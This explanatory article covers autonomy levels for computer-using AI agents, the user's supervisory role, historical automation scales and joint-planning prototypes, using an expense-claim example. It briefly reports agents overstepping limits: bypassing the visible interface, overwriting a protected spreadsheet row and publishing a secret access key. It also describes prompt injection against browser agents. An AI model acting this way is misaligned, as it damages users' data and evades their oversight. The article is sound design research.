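# Autonomy levels of computer-using AI agents and the role of the human operator

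## What a computer-using agent does and what its user does

A computer-using agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer much as a person would, by reading the screen, clicking, typing, opening files and running programs. Its user gives it the task, supervises the work and bears the consequences; older writing on automation calls this person the human operator. The agent's design determines how much it does before returning to the user, who plans the work, which actions need permission, when the agent may offer help unasked and how the user monitors the work.

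The word "agent" has no agreed meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether a language model directs its own steps and tool use. A system that stopped for permission before every click would hardly count as an agent under OpenAI's definition. The narrower term "computer-using agent" avoids most of this disagreement because it specifies what the system works on without specifying how independent it is.

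### The loop of reading and acting

At the centre of such an agent is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Ordinary software around the model supplies it with the state of the screen and carries out its instructions. The work then goes round in a loop:

1. The user states a goal in everyday language, such as "prepare my expense claim for October".
2. The software captures the screen and passes it to the model, either as a picture or as a list of the buttons, fields and labels on it. Operating systems and browsers already keep such a list, the accessibility tree, for the screen readers that blind people use.
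3. The model works out what the screen shows and puts out an action: click at this point, type this text, scroll, press these keys.
4. The software performs the action, waits for the screen to settle and captures it again.
5. The model reads the new screen and chooses the next action, until it reports that the task is finished, puts a question to the user or runs into a limit on the number of steps.

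*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the XLANG Lab, sets agents 108 long tasks on a real desktop. Its tests used a three-second pause after each action and a limit of 500 steps.

A screenshot shows whatever a person would see, including scanned receipts and charts, but the model has to click each button by its coordinates. The accessibility tree gives exact names but omits whatever the application's programmers left unlabelled. Many agents have another channel, writing and running code. The agent in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for instance, clicks, types and drags, and can also run commands on the same machine to inspect files or process long documents. These extra channels make enough difference that Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results for an older set of shorter tasks, records which agents had them.

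Two features of the loop matter to anyone supervising it. First, the agent works from screenshots, so the screen can change before it clicks. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a run in which a promotional pop-up drifted across a hotel-booking page. The agent found the close button correctly in each screenshot but clicked where the button had been a moment earlier. More reasoning does not fix this, because reasoning also takes time. Second, an agent may perform several actions between screenshots. When testers let Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from the first half of 2026, batch its actions, it averaged about 482 actions per task in 103 rounds of the loop. Batching saves time but gives a watching user fewer natural points to step in.

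An agent that edits a file directly with code is similarly hard to watch, because little of its work appears on the screen. In a purchase-order task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rewrote the underlying data of a spreadsheet and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new rows below. Claude Opus 4.7 worked mostly through the visible interface and kept the spreadsheet in order, though it missed an approval that arrived late by chat. Both models are now several releases old, but the choice between editing files directly and working through the interface remains.

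What an agent can do depends on the machine and accounts that somebody gives it. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists online forms, customer records, calendars, email drafts and software installation. An agent can also reach payments if the user has already signed in to a bank or saved a card in the browser, and a login that shows bank transactions usually opens the transfer page too. The visible buttons don't reliably show what an agent can do. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the user-visible interface in about a third of the 216 runs examined, for example by pulling data out of a web page's internals. In another case, an agent published a software project as the user had asked, but included a secret access key.

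### Capability, access, autonomy and initiative

Discussions of agents often conflate four properties that a designer can set, or at least measure, separately. Capability is how well the agent performs the tasks it attempts. Access is the set of applications, files, accounts and tools it can use. Autonomy is how far it is designed to work without the user's involvement. Initiative is whether the user starts a step by asking for it or the agent starts it by suggesting something or acting unasked.

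*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes autonomy from capability and access, using the word "agency" for roughly what access means here. In one of the paper's examples, an agent does well on benchmarks but must consult its user before each action, so it is capable but has low autonomy. In another, an agent's only tool is a calculator, so it can do almost nothing, but its autonomy is high if it runs all day in the background of an application and works through large volumes of sums unsupervised.

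Initiative is also distinct from autonomy. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that notices its user opening a search engine and proposes queries, but runs none until the user accepts. That agent takes the initiative with hardly any autonomy. If the calculator agent only works on sums it is given, it has autonomy but does not take the initiative.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice. They hold the model, the tools, the computer and the user's request constant and describe five different agents, each defined by the user's role, from operator (the user drives and the agent helps on demand) to observer. The framework that Lassiter and Bent use instead defines autonomy as an agent's *capacity* to operate without outside guidance, so a better model is more autonomous whether or not anybody wanted that. This definition obscures people's decision about how much to involve the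 user, though Feng and colleagues allow that capability may influence autonomy. A designer can make a strong agent ask more often at any time, but letting a weak agent run alone is sensible only for narrow and simple work.

### The expense claim

The differences are easier to see in an example. An employee has to prepare a monthly expense claim. The receipts are in an email inbox, the card charges are on a bank page, the employee keeps a running spreadsheet, and the finished claim goes through a company portal. An agent could do any of the steps below.

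| Step | Can the user undo it? | What needs the user's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the month's receipts in the inbox | Nothing to undo, as the agent only reads | Very little |
| 2. Match them to charges on the bank page | Nothing to undo, if the agent keeps off the payment pages | What to do about a charge with no receipt |
| 3. Write to a hotel or shop for a missing receipt | No, once the message has gone | Whether to write at all |
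| 4. Separate business from private spending | Yes, until submission | Most of it: the user knows who was at the dinner |
| 5. Enter dates, amounts and categories in the spreadsheet | Yes, if an earlier version survives | Categories that company policy leaves open |
| 6. Fill in a draft on the portal and attach the receipts | Yes, while it is still a draft | Very little, if the spreadsheet is right |
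| 7. Submit the claim | Only with the finance department's help | The whole claim, since the user vouches for it |

The steps that need judgement are not always the ones that are hard to undo. Classifying a dinner as "business" is easy to reverse, but hard for anyone except the user to get right. Filling in the draft needs little judgement because it is mostly copying.

*OSWorld 2.0* includes a similar task, a claim for travel to a conference and a talk. One agent's run took 493 steps across five applications. The agent first read the travel policy, because the portal required an account code for each type of expense and only the policy listed these codes. One lodging receipt listed four nights at $461.50 each, a service fee of $260.61, taxes of $247.38 and a total of $2,353.99, and only the total belonged in the claim. The employee number wasn't in the instructions or any email, so the agent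 opened an older claim to find it. It filtered the bank page by travel, checked the charges against the receipts, wrote a short program to assemble three attachments, filled in five expense lines and pressed submit at step 492.

That run scored 0.76 out of 1 on the benchmark. The submitted claim had a discrepancy in the location for the daily allowance and was missing some images from its attachments. The last click, which was the hardest to undo, worked and entered these earlier mistakes in the company's records under the employee's name.

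Besides typing the request for such a job, the user supplies facts that are not on the machine, signs in where the agent cannot, decides doubtful cases, watches or checks the work, and sometimes takes over. Users do not always know that this is expected of them. Shome and colleagues, in a 2026 study that Lassiter and Bent cite, found that some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. Some also hesitated to give an instruction because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it.

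### What agents can do in late 2026

Agents now get most of a long office task right. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page for its newest widely available model, reports a partial score of 89.3% on a set of tasks from OSWorld 2.1, the benchmark's current version, compared with 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has since released a successor to GPT-6 Astra, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists computer use among the improvements. In June, the best partial score on version 2.0 was 54.8%. Agents have also become faster. OpenAI estimated from simulated timing that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task, while a skilled person takes a median of 1.6 hours for tasks in the full set.

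A partial score gives credit for each checkpoint the agent passes, so an agent can earn credit for an expense claim with one wrong amount, even though the claim as a whole is wrong. Steel, which runs a public leaderboard for the benchmark, lists Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Anthropic's current model, at 77.9% partial credit but only 41.7% of tasks completed in full. That run used modified tasks and grading, so its scores are not exactly comparable with other entries. The gap between the two scores is still a fair indication of how often the agent leaves something for the user to catch.

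### Control or delegation: the debate of 1997

People were debating who should do the work long before these models existed. In 1997, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated the question at two conferences on user interfaces, and a magazine printed excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, a term he coined in 1982 for interfaces where the user points at things on the screen and acts on them in quick, small, reversible steps, seeing the result within a tenth of a second. His main argument was that people will take responsibility for a result if they understood what they were doing and could predict what the machine would do, and that an assistant acting out of sight weakens both conditions. He pointed to cockpits and reactor control rooms, where operators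 who are unsure what the automation will do tend to switch it off in an emergency, just when it might help. He also thought that people notice things no one would think to program a computer to look for. When his group plotted the cases of 4,700 young offenders, odd lines on the display looked like a software fault but turned out to be drug arrests that one county had processed on a single day. His argument about responsibility still holds, but the one about what people notice has weakened the most, since a present-day model can remark on an oddity that nobody told it to look for.

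Maes argued that people have to delegate once they have too much to keep track of, as they already do to assistants and students. The computer of the 1970s held only what its user had put there. By 1997 it was connected to a network that changed constantly, its typical user had no training, and the number of things to keep track of kept growing. She argued that better controls would not remove the need to delegate, because people do not want to do some jobs however good the controls are. She would not repair her own car engine, for example, even through a perfect interface. Users could also keep control of what they delegated. In her group's Kasbah system, a user who wanted to sell a second-hand CD could set an asking price of $12, a floor of $9, a deadline of two months and a style of bargaining, and leave the haggling to the agent.

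Maes and Shneiderman agreed on some points. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation, and said that users must be able to bypass them and should take responsibility for the agents they use. Shneiderman accepted adaptive machinery "below the table" as long as what the user saw stayed predictable. They still disagreed about whether users can leave the details to an agent and remain responsible. Shneiderman complained that the organisers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include the supervision of agents as a topic.

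Maes limited her case to applications where a mistake does little harm, such as recommending a web page, because she expected it to be very hard to build agents that are always right. The first two rows of the expense claim and most of the copying into a draft meet that condition, but submitting the claim and messaging a hotel do not. Shneiderman's demand for reversible actions and a person who answers for them applies fully to those two steps, so one agent working on one claim may need different treatment from step to step. In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research addressed this middle ground with principles for interfaces in which person and machine share the initiative.

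## Choosing a level of autonomy for a task

The five levels of Feng and colleagues differ in who plans the work, who carries it out and how the user can step in.

| Level and user's role | Who plans | Who acts | What the user controls | Work it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user | The user, while the agent does pieces on request | Every action: the agent waits for a request or for the user to accept a suggestion | Expert work with high stakes; learning a skill |
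| 2. Collaborator | Both, in a plan the user can edit | Both, often at the same time | Editing the agent's work, taking over at any point, a shared view of progress | Work the agent can do only in part, or that the user wants a share of |
| 3. Consultant | The agent, with the user's comments | Mostly the agent | Giving feedback, requesting changes, pausing; perhaps no takeover | Long work that depends on the user's knowledge and preferences |
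| 4. Approver | The agent | The agent | Allowing or refusing certain actions, supplying logins, setting in advance what needs approval | Many small decisions, none of them costly if wrong |
| 5. Observer | The agent | The agent | Reading the activity log; an emergency off-switch | Closed test environments; work that a user's intervention would make worse |

A higher level means only that the agent is designed to require less user involvement, and Feng and colleagues stress that more autonomy does not make an agent better. Their scale uses "operator" for the person, which can be confusing because OpenAI sold a computer-using agent called Operator in 2025. Feng and colleagues place that agent at level 2.

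### The operator role

At level 1 the agent stays in the background until the user calls on it, as most products sold as "copilots" do. The user decides what to do and in what order. Feng and colleagues imagine someone who wants to understand the economic effects of generative AI in the United States and chooses to read reports before looking for data. The agent summarises a report when the user presses a key, searches for literature on a phrase the user highlights, and offers code completions when the user starts to analyse a dataset. The same agent could have planned the whole study, but at this level it is designed to leave that to the user.

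An employee preparing an expense claim might open the inbox and see an offer from the agent to collect October's receipts. Once the employee accepts, the agent lists the receipts and stops. The employee opens the bank page, asks the agent to match the charges, and learns that one hotel charge has no receipt. The agent does not write to the hotel, because nobody has told it to. The employee asks for a draft message, changes a line and sends it, then marks which dinners were for business. The agent copies the finished spreadsheet into the portal when asked, and the employee reads the draft claim and presses submit.

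An agent that leaves long-term planning to the user is harder to build than it sounds, because any useful help involves some planning. For example, copying an expense spreadsheet into a portal means opening the form, adding a line for each expense and attaching the right files. A workable rule is that the agent may plan anything within the task the user requested, and stops when that task is done.

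A level 1 agent should also leave to the user any decision that depends on the user's preferences, but these decisions are easy to miss on a screen. A menu offering "travel meal" and "client entertainment" looks like any other field, yet an agent that picks the more likely entry makes a judgement the employee will have to answer for. Feng and colleagues leave both problems open. For a form with written rules, a designer can at least require the agent to leave a field blank whenever the policy allows more than one entry.

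The operator role makes most sense where mistakes have serious consequences and the user knows the work well. The user sees each result before building on it, and it is clear who made the decisions. Some people also prefer this role. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) reviews research on older adults and AI assistants, including work by Santini and colleagues in which many older people preferred agents that act only on request. Some liked unprompted reminders to exercise but insisted on being able to turn them off. That research concerned health and daily life, where people strongly value their independence, so the preference may be weaker for office paperwork.

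The main drawback is that the user has to be present throughout and know the steps. Somebody who has never filed a claim gets little from an agent that waits for instructions. If the agent proposes every next step and the user always accepts, the user is directing the work in name only, because the agent is doing the planning. If the user makes the same requests every month and never changes the results, the level of autonomy is probably too low for that part of the work.

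### From collaborator to observer

When the employee acts as a collaborator, the agent drafts a list of steps for the claim and the employee edits it, perhaps choosing to handle the dinners and leave the receipts to the agent. Both then work at the same time. The employee can correct the agent's entries, or take over if it keeps repeating the same search. This level needs the most communication of the five. The agent may be busy when the user wants it, and a new user does not yet know what it does well, so the user must partly guess how to divide the work the first few times.

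A user acting as a consultant gives opinions while the agent does nearly all the work. The employee might read the proposed plan, tell the agent to leave out a private card, and later answer a question about a dinner. If a category is wrong, the employee sends a comment and the agent changes it. Feng and colleagues note that the user may have no way to take direct control at this level, though the user can pause the agent and have it redo a step. How well this works depends largely on whether the agent asks about things the user knows. If an account code is in the travel policy, the agent doesn't need to ask the employee for it.

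An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or has reached an action that needs permission. In Feng and colleagues' example of a written report, a level 3 agent may ask the user what the report needs, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. For the expense claim, the employee would say in advance that messages and submission need approval, sign in to the bank when asked, and next see the claim as a finished draft. This saves a lot of attention but makes it tempting to approve without reading, and an agent that stores passwords gives attackers more to steal. A yes-or-no request can also leave out choices the agent made earlier. The conference claim in *OSWorld 2.0* already had the wrong details and missing images when the agent reached the submit button, and a prompt reading "Submit this claim?" would not have shown either problem.

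At level 5, where the user is only an observer, the agent would file the expense claim in the company's records without the user's involvement and leave a log of its steps. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of this level may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors compound when nobody intervenes. They make an exception for sealed environments, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world, and for material so complicated that the user's corrections would add errors. An expense claim on a live company portal fits neither exception.

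The difference between approver and observer can be slight in practice. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a level 4 agent that fails without help but succeeds after a single, simple approval. They conclude that the two carry similar risks.

### Older scales and the trouble with a single number

Engineers were grading automation long before this. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, fully autonomous robots did not exist, and a computer that took over part of the work seemed the practical compromise. Their ten levels describe how a person and a computer settle one decision. In the wording that later became standard, they run roughly as follows:

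1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts and then always informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts and informs the person only if the computer itself determines that it should.
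10. It decides and acts with no part for the person.

These levels do not correspond one-to-one with the newer ones. Level 5 here, acting on approval, occurs near both ends of the scale that Feng and colleagues use, when an operator accepts a suggested search and when an approver allows a submission. The two situations differ in who planned the steps leading up to the decision, which a scale for single decisions does not record. The older scale also has no level for two parties working in parallel. It does separate a veto from an approval, which the five user roles do not. This matters when the user is absent, because the action then goes ahead under a veto rule but not under an approval rule.

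Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, kept the idea of levels but let the level differ between four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. An expense agent could have high automation for gathering and analysing, since it searches the inbox alone and matches receipts to charges. Automation could be low for deciding, because the employee sorts business from private spending, and it could be high for drafting but low for submitting, which are both part of acting. Parasuraman and colleagues would judge each setting first by its effects on the person, including mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and second by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its actions.

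An outlines a similar division for looking up health information. The agent might search only the sources a user names or choose sources based on the user's past searches, and it might return the top results or combine them into a summary. A user could reasonably want a full summary drawn only from sources they picked, and a single number for autonomy can't describe that combination.

In a 2020 article available from STS Roundtable, Ben Shneiderman, who argued against Maes in 1997, wrote that a single scale from manual to automatic can only represent cases where more automation means less human control. One of his counterexamples is a phone camera, which sets the focus and exposure automatically but leaves the photographer in charge of the picture. He also quotes Sheridan, who was surprised in 2000 that readers had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected". Shneiderman's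 criticism also applies to the five user roles, because Feng and colleagues define autonomy as working without the user's involvement. Their levels are useful for describing how one agent handles one task, but a single level for a whole product hides the differences between tasks that a user most needs to know about.

### A procedure for choosing

Because the right level can change from step to step, the choice is easier with the task already broken into steps, as in the expense claim. For each step, the person choosing can then work through five points:

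1. Can the user undo this step without anyone else's help? If not, the agent should come back to the user first, however good it is.
2. What would a mistake cost, who would bear the cost, and would anybody notice in time? A wrong category is trivial to fix in a draft and becomes a false statement to the employer once the claim goes in.
3. Could this user recognise a mistake? If not, their approval is a formality, and a second reviewer or narrower access will protect them better.
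4. How often does the agent get this kind of step right, in the software it will actually use?
5. Does the user gain anything by doing the step personally?

A rough calculation weighs the cost of a mistake, the user's chance of catching it and the agent's error rate against the cost of asking. Let *e* be the chance that the agent has the step wrong, *c* the chance that the user would catch the error if asked, *h* the cost of an error that gets through, and *t* the cost of stopping to ask. Asking is worthwhile when

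*e* × *c* × *h* > *t*

Suppose the agent gets 2% of expense categories wrong, a careful employee catches nine errors in ten, and each missed error leads to 40 minutes of correspondence with the finance department. Checking then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × 40 = 0.72 minutes of correspondence per entry, or about 43 seconds. Glancing down the column takes less time than that, so it is worth doing, but reopening every receipt probably isn't. If the employee would catch only half the errors, the saving drops to 24 seconds per entry.

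The calculation also implies that as models improve and *e* falls, fewer questions are worth asking, unless *h* is very large. It is a poor guide to rare and severe harms because nobody has a good estimate of *e* for them, so the first point is a fixed rule that does not depend on the calculation.

An agent that rarely makes a mistake on any single step can still fail many long tasks because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 50 steps without a mistake only 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is 95%. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so their actual completion rates may be higher. The gap between partial credit and fully completed tasks on OSWorld also suggests that errors accumulate.

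For an employee who has filed many claims, the five points lead to something like this:

| Step | User's role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find receipts and match them to charges | Approver | The agent only reads; the employee signs in and hears about charges without receipts |
| Write to a hotel or shop | Operator | Nobody can recall a message once it has gone |
| Separate business from private spending | Operator | The employee knows who was at the dinner |
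| Fill in the spreadsheet | Consultant | Easy to undo, but some categories need the employee's view |
| Fill in the draft on the portal | Approver | Mostly copying, and easy to undo |
| Submit | Operator | The employee vouches for the whole claim |

An employee would struggle to keep track of a separate autonomy setting for every step. It helps to group the steps, so that the agent gathers everything, the employee sorts it, the agent fills in the forms and the employee submits them. The interface then has to make only three handovers obvious.

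### When the user gains by doing the work

The fifth point is the easiest to neglect, because lost skill does not show up in the finished task. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested how AI assistance affects skill in a randomised experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). Their 52 participants were mostly junior software developers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. All of them completed short programming tasks with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could see their code and write a correct solution on request. Both groups then took a quiz without AI.

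The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, but this difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a person needs to check AI-written code.

These participants were operators under the five-level scheme, because the assistant waited for them to ask and they remained in charge of the task. Feng and colleagues recommend levels 1 and 2 for people who are learning, but in this experiment the operator role alone did not protect learning. How people used the assistant seems to have mattered more. Participants who mostly had it write or repair their code averaged below 40% on the quiz, while those who asked it about concepts, or had it explain the code it produced, averaged 65% or more. Each of these groups was small and people chose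 their own way of working, so part of the difference may reflect who was keener to learn. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment did not test whether the gap lasts.

A designer who wants to protect learning therefore has to restrict what the agent does as well as when it acts, for instance by having it explain and check work but not write it. Few employees would learn much from copying amounts into a portal, but a finance trainee who will later have to catch errors in other people's claims might learn a good deal from sorting the expenses by hand.

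### Should anyone build a fully autonomous agent?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Hugging Face argue that the risks to people grow with the amount of control they hand over. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code without limits set by a person, which makes it impossible to list in advance what it might do. A mistake that would only produce a bad sentence in a chatbot can then delete a file or make a payment. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported a large Soviet missile attack and people averted a disaster by checking other systems. They argue that agents with some human control can still deliver many of the benefits, so the final step to full autonomy adds a lot of risk for little gain.

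Several companies hold that users are too cautious with the agents they have. Anthropic calls this a "deployment overhang". Its evidence includes its own staff's use of its coding agent in late 2025, when success on the hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports similar arguments from OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. On this view, unneeded supervision wastes people's time, and a stream of pointless approvals trains them to stop reading the requests.

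Someone who agrees with Mitchell and colleagues can reply that a rising success rate is weak evidence about rare, serious failures, and that these figures come from a company that sells agents and from staff who know them unusually well. Mistakes in coding are also easier to fix than many others, because programmers can run tests and restore an earlier version, whereas a sent email cannot be recalled. The companies' best answer is that human control often protects less than it appears to. A tired approver who clicks through fifty prompts might make better decisions if shown only the five that matter.

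The two positions conflict less than they appear to. The staff in Anthropic's figures still stepped in about three times per session, so the figures support moving some coding work from collaborator towards approver, but not removing the user. Mitchell and colleagues oppose removing the user, but most of their argument is compatible with an agent that works alone for an hour and then consults the user. They have reason to worry about drift, because a user who approves everything has in practice become an observer without anyone deciding that this should happen. For computer-using agents with real accounts, the case against level 5 looks sound and is much stronger than the case for holding every task at level 1.

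### Where products stood at the end of 2025

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) recorded the design of 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025 and compared them using the five levels.

| Kind of agent | Number | Typical levels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 | ChatGPT Agent, which reached 4 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 | Perplexity Comet |
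| Enterprise workflow agents | 13 | 1 to 2 during set-up, often 3 to 5 once running | HubSpot Breeze, at 5 when an event triggers it |

Autonomy varied widely within products. An ordinary chat could be at level 1 while a "deep research" job in the same window ran at levels 3 to 5. Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate which requests will trigger real actions. ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout. Comet went ahead once it had a request, and users could not easily intervene until it finished.

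Enterprise agents spread the user's role across different people and times. An employee sets the triggers, actions and limits on a visual canvas, with close control over each. The agent may then run whenever an email arrives or a record changes, with nobody present. A colleague whose records it changes may never have seen the settings. HubSpot's builder required approval for actions by default, but agents with automatic triggers could run in the background without approval.

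Twenty of the 30 agents had documented controls for pausing or stopping them. Four that ran autonomously had none, and some enterprise platforms offered only a way to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

Browser agents were the most autonomous group, and they read web pages written by strangers. This exposes them to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. Staufer and colleagues found documented weaknesses of this kind in two of the five browser agents. By the criteria above, unfamiliar input is a reason for more user involvement, but these agents involved users less than the other groups did.

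The index is limited as evidence because it draws on public documents and company correspondence rather than tests of how the agents behaved. Developers commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries. The index also includes only agents able to work at level 2 or above, so it cannot show how common purely operator-level tools were.

Early in 2026 OpenClaw became popular. It is an open-source agent that runs on its owner's machine, takes requests through ordinary messaging apps and can start work on a schedule. Staufer and colleagues mention it as a source of new attention and concern. The owner of an agent that works between requests is close to the observer's role unless they set up approvals. Scores from this autumn show that computer-using agents have also become much more reliable on long office tasks. That strengthens the case for level 4 in reversible work such as matching receipts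 or filling in drafts, though a submitted claim is still just as hard to withdraw.

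## Dividing the planning, and deciding when the agent should ask

Someone has to plan how to divide the expense claim into blocks for the agent and the employee. Computer scientists call this task decomposition, which means breaking a goal into smaller tasks, ordering them and deciding what each one passes to the next. A language model can do this in seconds for most office work, so users can largely choose how much of it to do themselves.

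A useful step ends in something a person can check without redoing the work. For example, "Match the charges to the receipts" produces a list of matches and gaps. "Deal with the hotel" is too vague, since it could mean finding a receipt, disputing a charge or writing to the front desk. An irreversible action should have its own step, so that nobody overlooks it inside a harmless one.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers who work with agents, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers split tasks into pieces they could test separately, which confined the changes to a few files and left the agent fewer decisions to make. One learned to do this after an agent left alone on a project made an important technical decision, lost track of it hours later and made a different one.

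### Four ways to divide the planning

The user can keep the plan and hand out one step at a time, as in the operator role. This lets the user change the plan without telling the agent, but often only the user knows the plan, so the agent cannot notice that a step is missing. If instructing the agent takes longer than doing the steps would, the user is keeping too much of the planning.

A second way to divide the planning is for the user and the agent to edit one written plan and split its steps between them. The agent usually writes the first draft. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a user studying the economic effects of AI gives the agent the reports to read and keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis. The user has to read the plan carefully. The arrangement has probably failed if the user accepts every draft unchanged or keeps taking back steps that the plan gave to the agent.

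Commenting on a draft and letting the agent rewrite it takes less effort. The same imaginary user might object to any data analysis until they have seen the research questions, and the agent would drop that step. The user doesn't need to know how to write a plan, but does have to check that the agent changed the right thing. Having to repeat a comment suggests that it didn't.

The agent can also plan alone and show the user the plan only for information. This takes the user almost no effort and suits routine work that is easy to reverse. However, the user may never have looked at the plan, so displaying it does not mean the user agreed to it. If users often stop the agent halfway because it took a route they would have ruled out at once, they needed input into the plan before the agent started.

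### The expense claim as a shared plan

For the October claim, the agent's draft and the employee's edits might produce this:

| Step | Owner | Finished when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the travel policy and list the account codes | Agent | Every type of expense has a code or a question mark |
| 2. Collect receipts and match them to card charges | Agent | Each charge has a receipt or is on a list of gaps |
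| 3. Mark charges as business or private and decide what to do about the gaps | Employee | No charge is unmarked |
| 4. Draft a message to the hotel about its missing receipt | Agent | The draft is ready to read |
| 5. Edit and send the message | Employee | The hotel has it |
| 6. Fill in the spreadsheet and the portal draft | Agent | The totals agree and every line has its attachment |
| 7. Read the claim and submit it | Employee | The portal confirms it |

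The employee's main edit was to move step 3, the sorting, ahead of the spreadsheet. In the agent's original order, it would have entered private charges and then had to remove them. The employee also split the hotel message into two steps, drafting and sending, because only sending it could do harm.

The last column matters as much as the owners. If the conditions for finishing had included "every line has its attachment", the agent that filed the conference claim in *OSWorld 2.0* would have had a reason to look for the missing images before submitting.

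The plan will probably change once work starts. If the hotel refunds part of its bill while the agent is matching charges, somebody has to decide whether the claim shows the original amount or the amount after the refund. The agent can add that decision to step 3, but shouldn't quietly make it in step 6.

### How Magentic-UI and Cocoa build joint planning

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a research prototype from Microsoft that works in a browser, runs code and handles files. Its planning goes as follows:

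1. A lead agent, the orchestrator, reads the request and asks the user a question if the request seems unclear.
2. It writes a plan in ordinary sentences. Each step has a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it.
3. The user edits the steps directly, types a comment or asks for a new plan. Nothing runs until the user accepts.
4. During the work, the orchestrator keeps checking whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still makes sense. If it needs a new plan, it returns to the user for approval.

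Mozannar and colleagues could have written plans as computer programs, which would have allowed more complicated sequences, but fewer users could have read them. They also listed the user as a member of the team of agents, so the orchestrator can hand the user a step, such as proving to a website that a human is present. They instructed the orchestrator to try the other agents first. They settled on the wording of that instruction by trying out the system, because they had no data showing when it should interrupt the user.

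*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) is a system for scientists built into a document editor. (Feng also led the work on the five levels.) A researcher highlights a question in their notes and picks one of several proposed plans, which appears in the document as a list of steps. A switch on each step assigns it to the agent or the researcher. The agent can run straight through or one step at a time, and it stops at any step assigned to the researcher.

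Cocoa also lets the researcher correct what a step produced before the next step uses it, for instance by deleting irrelevant papers from a search. If an edit makes the later steps pointless, the agent replaces them. In the expense claim, the employee could remove a colleague's receipt before the agent added it to the spreadsheet. Magentic-UI mostly settles the plan first and reopens it when something goes wrong or the user steps in, whereas Cocoa is designed on the assumption that partial results will change what people want. Some Cocoa users disliked losing the old steps when the agent replanned, because they wanted to refer back to the earlier results.

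### What happened when people shared the work

Feng, Pu and colleagues tested Cocoa with 16 researchers, who worked on tasks from their own projects, once with Cocoa and once with an ordinary chat window connected to the same agent. On a five-point scale, the median rating for how easily they could steer the agent was 4 with Cocoa and 3 with chat. Ratings for ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. Participants spent 54% of the chat session reading the agent's output and 34% of the Cocoa session, where they spent more time correcting it. They changed the wording of 28 of the 86 steps they completed and gave 15 steps a different owner.

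Most of those participants gave nearly everything to the agent, partly from curiosity and partly because time was short. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own research and kept more steps for themselves, typically close reading, arguments and decisions about what was new in a project. People may need practice before the way they divide steps with the agent reflects what they want, so a designer who watches only first sessions would probably conclude that users don't want to keep any steps.

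*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a finer division with no plan agreed in advance. A browser extension shows the agent's next action for up to five seconds and carries it out unless the user objects. This corresponds to the level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale where the human has a limited time to veto. The user can also take over at any point and then hand back control.

| Who worked on the 27 web tasks | Success | Average steps by the person |
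|---|---|---|
| Agent alone (GPT-4o) | 48% | 0 |
| Person alone | 89% | 9.9 |
| Person with GPT-4o | 95% | 1.1 |
| Person with a much weaker model | 81% | 4.2 |

The person's share of the steps fell to 15% with GPT-4o, and the pair still did slightly better than the person alone, but by fewer than two tasks out of 27. The three people tested had also written the paper and knew how the tool behaved. The weak model in the bottom row succeeded alone on 4% of tasks, and people did worse with it than without it.

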